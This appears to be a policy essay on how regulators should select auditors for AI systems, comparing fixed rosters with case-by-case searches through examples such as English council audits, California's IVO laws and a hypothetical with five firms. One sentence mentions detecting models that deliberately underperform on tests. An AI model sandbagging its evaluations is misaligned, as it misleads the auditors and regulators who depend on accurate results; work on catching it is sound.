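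Their other estimate, of the total work in a single audit, is more useful for planning. Running a model through standard benchmarks might take one to three people one week. If the risks are high, having experts probe the same model for dangerous abilities might take 10 to 100 people one month. A regulator could therefore hand off the benchmark testing and still have nearly all of the work left to do.

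The three-step rule also has weaknesses. The study shows who audits in nine industries but doesn't measure how well they do it. Aviation is one of its main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the American regulator let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself. Dividing audit work the way aviation does would repeat that mistake.

The measurements are also crude. Stein and colleagues judge how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by the number of pages in its international standards. They judge public concern by counting Google News results, which gives 43 million for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and 11.8 million for planes. They rate information about radio devices as highly sensitive, even though private bodies do most of the testing of these devices.

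Nine cases, nearly all from one country, can't show that criticality caused the differences. Stein and colleagues point out that politics and accidents of history also shaped these regimes. Their rule is best treated as a sensible checklist. Its first step would be worth following even without the nine cases, because it is risky to let a company choose who examines a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

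Public bodies will also need extra help when several developers release models at once. Stein and colleagues suggest that these bodies keep a pool of accredited specialists from universities and private firms, with standing contracts so that they can appoint the right ones quickly.

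## When does case-by-case selection work better than a fixed roster?

A pool of specialists with standing contracts becomes a fixed roster if every audit has to go to somebody in the pool. Case-by-case selection lets the regulator choose an auditor from outside the pool.

Case-by-case selection is usually better for an unusual or very dangerous system, while a roster is usually better for large numbers of similar audits, such as yearly checks on hiring tools. For cases in between, the choice depends mostly on how many good auditors there are.

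### The case for a fresh search

Whoever draws up a roster has to guess which skills future audits will need. A regulator that listed five firms in 2023 because they were good at testing chatbots might now need someone who can audit an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment. With case-by-case selection, the regulator can look for an auditor with the skills that the particular system requires.

Conflicts of interest also vary from case to case. A firm can be independent when it joins the roster and start advising a developer six months later. A regulator with a roster can also check for conflicts before each audit, but it may find that every qualified firm on the list has one. Suppose each listed firm has a 30% chance of a conflict with any given company. If only one firm has the right skills, there is a 30% chance that the regulator has no eligible auditor. If three firms do, the chance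 falls to 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), assuming their conflicts are unrelated. That assumption is optimistic for a frontier developer that hires consultants from across the field.

Case-by-case selection also gives newcomers a chance. If a university group invents a better way to catch models that deliberately underperform on tests, a regulator that searches each time can hire the group for its next audit, while one with a fixed roster may have to wait years for the list to reopen.

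Short lists also make auditors and companies familiar with each other. If five firms take turns auditing a developer once a year, each returns every five years, perhaps with some of the same staff. The firms may also copy one another's methods and hire one another's people. If they end up with the same blind spots, their five audits amount to far fewer than five independent opinions. A case-by-case search can bring in an auditor who works differently, provided the regulator looks beyond the people it already knows.

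### The case for a roster

A roster is fast because the regulator has already done most of the vetting. For example, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that appoints auditors for English councils and for police and fire bodies, put its contracts out to tender in April 2022. According to PSAA's *Auditor appointment process 2022*, it began consulting these bodies on their proposed auditors on 17 October, and its board approved the appointments on 16 December. PSAA took eight months to appoint auditors to about 470 bodies for five years, while the US Justice Department once took 15 months to select a single corporate monitor.

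Searching for an auditor each time is also expensive if there are many audits. Suppose a roster costs a regulator $500,000 a year to vet and supervise, while each careful search costs $50,000. The two methods cost the same at ten audits a year. A regulator that audits six frontier developers a year would save money by searching, but one that audits 200 hiring tools would spend $10 million on searches.

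Audit results are easier to compare when the same few firms produce them. If two banks' credit-scoring systems go through the same tests, a difference in their results probably reflects the systems, but it may reflect only the auditors' methods if each bank uses a different specialist with a different method.

A roster also makes auditors easier to supervise. An inspector can read a good share of five firms' files every year, and a firm that wants to stay on the list has more reason to be careful than a specialist whom the regulator hires once.

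A roster also leaves less room for favouritism in each appointment, because the regulator sets the entry criteria before anyone knows which company needs an audit. The Justice Department could have defended John Ashcroft's appointment as a monitor more easily if he had come from a list open to any applicant. But favouritism can also affect who gets onto the list, where it does more damage because a place may bring years of work.

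### Taking the choice away from the company is a separate reform

Two questions are easy to confuse here: whether the auditor has to come from a list, and whether the audited company gets to choose. Any combination of answers is possible:

| | The auditor must be on an approved list | There is no fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses | Gujarat's old rules; most EU assessments by notified bodies | New York's hiring audits; most audits of frontier developers |
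| Somebody else chooses | Gujarat's new rules; English council audits | The European Commission's power to appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model |

The new rules in the Gujarat experiment made audit reports far more accurate, but plants used accredited auditors under both the old and new rules, so the experiment compared the two rows in the left column. It is evidence for changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked, but not for abolishing the list.

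The history of credit ratings doesn't settle the question either, because the board the US Senate wanted would still have had to decide which agencies were eligible.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that compares case-by-case selection with a fixed roster while keeping the same party in charge of choosing the auditor. Support for case-by-case selection therefore depends on arguments about auditors' fit for the job, conflicts of interest and the supply of auditors.

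### A hypothetical with five firms and three systems

Imagine a regulator with five firms on its roster: an accounting firm, a medical device laboratory, a biometrics laboratory, a cybersecurity company and a company that tests language models. It has to arrange audits of three systems:

- **Hospital triage.** The software ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor.
- **Border face recognition.** The system compares travellers' faces with a watchlist. (Ignore the EU rule that gives this kind of assessment to a public authority.)
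- **A frontier model.** The model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The regulator could assign each audit to the next firm on its roster, choose the best available firm from the roster, or run an open search. In this invented example, a firm on the roster can start within three weeks. An open search takes 12 weeks, about the US target for choosing a monitor, plus time for security clearances.

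| | Next firm on the list | Best available firm on the list | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | Accounting firm: poor fit, no conflict, 3 weeks | Medical laboratory: good fit, no conflict, 3 weeks | University hospital team: slightly better fit, no conflict, 12 weeks |
| Border face recognition | Medical laboratory: poor fit, no conflict, 3 weeks | Language model company: moderate fit, no conflict, 3 weeks | University biometrics group: good fit, no conflict, 16 weeks |
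| Frontier model | Biometrics laboratory: poor fit, no conflict, 3 weeks | Language model company: moderate fit, serious conflict, 3 weeks | Microbiologists and safeguards testers: good fit, no conflict, 20 weeks |

Assigning auditors in turn is a bad method for all three systems. It is fair to the firms, but accountants end up examining a medical tool while a medical laboratory has no work.

The regulator should pick the medical laboratory to audit the hospital's software. The university team is a little better, but choosing it would mean the hospital used the software for nine more weeks before anyone checked whether it ranks heart attacks too low.

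Choosing an auditor for border face recognition is harder. The biometrics laboratory can't fairly audit the vendor's accuracy tests because it helped design them last year. The language model company knows how to design tests but has never worked with faces. If the regulator lets the company bring in two biometrics specialists from outside the list, it could probably do a good audit in well under 16 weeks. If every member of the team has to come from a listed firm, the regulator should search for another auditor, unless the border agency is about to switch the system on.

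The roster doesn't work for the frontier model. None of the five firms employs a microbiologist, and the language model company earns a third of its income from this developer. The cybersecurity company could usefully check how well the developer guards the model against theft, but that doesn't answer the question about weapons. A search is clearly better, although 20 weeks is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

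The regulator could shorten that delay by searching before it needs anyone. It can predict that it will need microbiologists who know how to test a model, even though it can't know what next year's model will be like. If it vetted three such teams in advance, it would have a roster for biological risks, and the roster would then work better in this case too. The example favours case-by-case selection for the frontier model only because the five invented firms lack that expertise.

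### Licensed private verifiers

The most developed argument for an approved list comes from people who want governments to license private regulators. In Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, the system would work like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars or hiring without unjustified gaps between groups.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that result.
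3. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The government supervises the private regulators and sets rules to keep them competing honestly.

Besides auditing, these regulators could write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations. A regulator for banks might build its own AI tools and require its client banks to let the tools sample their transactions automatically.

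Hadfield and Clark think competition would produce better methods than a government could develop itself. A licensed firm with an outdated method could lose its clients to one with a better method, which answers one of the main complaints about rosters. A firm could also get licences in several countries, so a company wouldn't need a different regulator in each.

But a company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. The government can discourage leniency by withdrawing licences from regulators that miss the required results, which should work fairly well for harms that happen often, such as fraudulent payments. It would work badly for biological weapons, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records for ten years, and the government would discover the difference only after a disaster. Hadfield and Clark, who were affiliated with OpenAI and Anthropic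 respectively, accept that their model won't suit every circumstance.

Fathom, an American think tank, promotes a related idea called independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (Digital Watch, 2026) summarises a February 2026 panel at which Fathom's Shana Mansbach described a market of government-authorised IVOs that would test AI systems for outcomes such as child safety and data privacy. Companies would go to them voluntarily to get clearer liability, easier access to insurance, and a seal that customers trust. In a lawsuit, a company with a verified system would be presumed to have taken heightened care, though the other side could try to rebut this.

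**What the law says so far.** Several American governments have taken up the idea, but none has built a working system yet:

| | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The state designates IVOs, but nobody has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Law; the main ban starts on 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits |
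| Virginia SB 384 | Law since April 2026 | Orders a study of an IVO system |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The legislature has passed it | Sets up a voluntary pilot |
| Federal Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | The federal government would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire them |

DLA Piper (2026) describes the federal draft, and Fathom (2026) describes the Virginia law. Of the five, only the federal draft would both require an audit and use an approved list.

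SB 813 became much weaker in the legislature. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that the 2025 version might let a developer use its certification as a defence in court. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. Amendments in August 2026 also removed a planned state commission on AI safety. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 in January and later approved the final version 39 to 0.

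California's Government Operations Agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. The state must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance because it misrepresented its work, let its cybersecurity lapse or had a conflict that impaired its independence. The law leaves the choice of IVO to the company being assessed, which can pay the IVO market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

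AB 1405 creates a broader list. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register, give the state specified information, pay a fee and follow rules on independence. The public will be able to report misconduct. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bans them from seeking or accepting one while they work on the audit. Registration will make auditors easier to trace, but it will be much weaker evidence of their skill than passing a demanding test.

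The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813. It argued that the state might officially favor particular methods before anyone knew which were best. It also objected that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent check on an applicant's methods, so a very good auditor and a mediocre one might get the same designation.

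Strict entry requirements would keep out mediocre auditors, but they would also favour today's established methods. California could reduce this problem by designating auditors for narrow kinds of work and asking them to find planted faults in a test system rather than follow a particular method.

The alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because a company without one might look careless in court. That could happen. If insurers and large customers also insisted on a designated IVO, California would have something close to a fixed roster without requiring one.

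### What happened when England ran short of auditors

Local audits in England nearly stopped despite an arrangement that is excellent in principle. The system has a register, a tender and a central body that chooses the auditor for each client, and almost every eligible council, police force and fire service has joined the scheme.

The share of local bodies that published audited accounts on time fell as follows:

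| Financial year | On time |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 97% |
| 2019–20 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 1% |

The figures up to 2021–22 come from the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023), and the last one comes from *Local audit reform* (2024), a strategy from MHCLG, the local government ministry. By September 2023, 918 audit opinions were outstanding.

The government eventually set final dates for councils to publish their accounts. An auditor who hadn't finished by then could issue a "disclaimed" opinion, meaning they couldn't reach a conclusion. Of 457 audits for 2024–25, PSAA (2026) counted 183 clean opinions at the February deadline and 188 disclaimed because of it. Another 36 hadn't arrived. Eichler (2026), in *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*, reports that the problem has spread to the accounts of the whole British public sector,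 which were disclaimed for the third year in a row.

**Few firms wanted the work.** When PSAA held its 2022 tender, England had only ten registered suppliers, and three chose not to take part. PSAA awarded contracts to six firms (PSAA, 2022). Grant Thornton got 36% of the work, although PSAA had wanted no firm to have more than 34%. PSAA's chair called it a "sellers' market", and PSAA advised councils to expect their total fees to rise by about 150%.

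Brackley, Jose and colleagues put the average fee increase at 238% in one year in *Administrative Paralysis*. Their figure is so high partly because they start from the original fees, before extra recurring work. At that rate, a £50,000 audit would cost £169,000. They say an audit director's hourly rate rose from £165 to £414. Some increase was overdue, since a government review had found in 2020 that fees were at least 25% too low for the work, but the firms' fees rose while most of the audits were late.

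A shortage also makes it hard to punish a bad auditor. PSAA could hardly drop a firm with more than a third of the work if nobody else was willing to take it. The roster's great advantage is that firms fear losing their place, and that fear disappears when the regulator is the more dependent side. The payment terms are lenient too, since firms now receive the whole fee once they have done 75% of the work, according to Brackley and colleagues.

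**The roster wasn't the only cause.** Private firms did all council audits in 2015–16, when 97% of accounts were on time, so private auditing alone can't explain the collapse. Starting in 2017–18, the government set an earlier deadline. The pandemic also disrupted audits, and councils' accounts became harder to check. MHCLG blames a lack of auditors, poor coordination between the many bodies in charge, and needlessly complex accounts.

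By June 2024, auditors had completed 88% of council audits in Scotland and 91% in Wales, compared with 32% in England. Brackley and colleagues credit the central public oversight that Scotland and Wales kept and England gave up. The comparison gives some support to that explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of oversight from differences in councils, staff and funding. It also doesn't show whether England would have done better with a new auditor search for each council, which would have left hundreds of councils competing for the same few firms.

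This case should worry AI regulators because auditors for frontier AI are even scarcer. An appointing body can choose carefully and still have nobody to appoint. A list with strict entry requirements can also make the shortage worse. Only a key audit partner, a senior accountant with a special registration, can lead an English local audit. ICAEW, the accountants' institute that keeps the register, says the 107 active partners are too few and the requirements keep new firms out. ICAEW represents accountants who might want the work, but the tender results support its view.

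PSAA also had nobody to send when no firm would take an audit, and its representative told AB magazine that it "would love there to be somebody". A law of April 2026 creates a Local Audit Office, which will take over appointments and must secure a suitable range of auditors, as MHCLG's *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025) had planned. The office can also carry out audits itself, in which case *Providers of audit services* (2026), part of the new legislation, requires independent people to inspect its work. An AI regulator that uses a roster would be wise to have a similar public team for audits that private firms refuse.

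### Combining a roster with a choice for each audit

A regulator can get much of the speed of a roster and much of the fit of a search by separating entry to the list from appointment to the job. Any auditor could apply at any time and qualify for a narrow kind of work. For each audit, the regulator would then:

1. Remove every firm that lacks the skills this system needs.
2. Remove every firm with a conflict of interest in this case.
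3. If several firms remain, draw one at random or choose one and record the reasons.
4. If none remains, search outside the list, or let a listed firm lead a team of outside specialists.

PSAA already does something like the first three steps. When it matches firms with councils, it mainly considers conflicts of interest, but also where a "fresh pair of eyes" might help and where one firm has too much of the local work. A council can object to the proposed firm, but PSAA makes the final decision.

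Choosing the auditor by lottery protects against favouritism by the regulator and pressure from the company, since neither can steer the result. It also costs almost nothing. But it works only if the firms in the draw can do the job about equally well, as most could in Gujarat. In the invented example, a draw among all five firms would give the hospital only a one-in-five chance of getting the medical laboratory. If the regulator first removed the unsuitable firms, only the laboratory would be left, and a lottery would serve no purpose.

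Random assignment suits credit-scoring and CV-screening systems, once enough firms can test them. For a model that poses biological risks, the regulator will normally have to choose an auditor deliberately and explain its choice. A regulator could also pick at random from the three best candidates, which loses a little expertise but makes it pointless for the company to lobby for its favourite.

A list of approved auditors risks slowly closing to new firms. The six firms' contracts with PSAA originally covered five years of accounts, but PSAA's *Current Tender Opportunities* shows that it has extended them by two years, to 2029–30. The extension gives councils some stability, but seven years is far too long to keep the same list of AI auditors.

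PSAA has tried to keep the market open in other ways. It divided its 2022 tender into 13 lots of different sizes, let newcomers assist experienced firms, and set up a separate purchasing system for small contracts between the big tenders. Two firms new to the scheme, Bishop Fleming and Azets, won 7% of the work between them. Brackley and colleagues found that the only councils these two firms audited were districts, while the established firms kept most of the larger councils. That is a modest result, but a newcomer can use small jobs to build the experience it needs for big ones.

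Dividing a list by speciality won't necessarily bring in specialists. A contract notice on the British government's Find a Tender website names four suppliers for property work and four for digital work under an agreement that runs until December 2029. Ernst & Young and Grant Thornton are on both lists. They may be good at both, but an AI regulator that wanted microbiologists would need to require them explicitly, because large firms without any could apply to a category called "biology".

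The entry stage can't resolve conflicts of interest either. In another notice on Find a Tender, the National Audit Office gives conflicts 5% of the marks and the firms' rates 40%. A low weight is understandable when nobody knows which clients a firm will get, but it means somebody has to check for conflicts again before every audit.

The right to search outside the list also needs a limit, because a regulator could use it to favor friends. The regulator should have to publish why no listed firm was suitable, and someone other than the official who chose the auditor should approve the choice. The published reasons would also help maintain the list. If a regulator keeps going outside it for people who can test biological safeguards, it should invite some of them to join.
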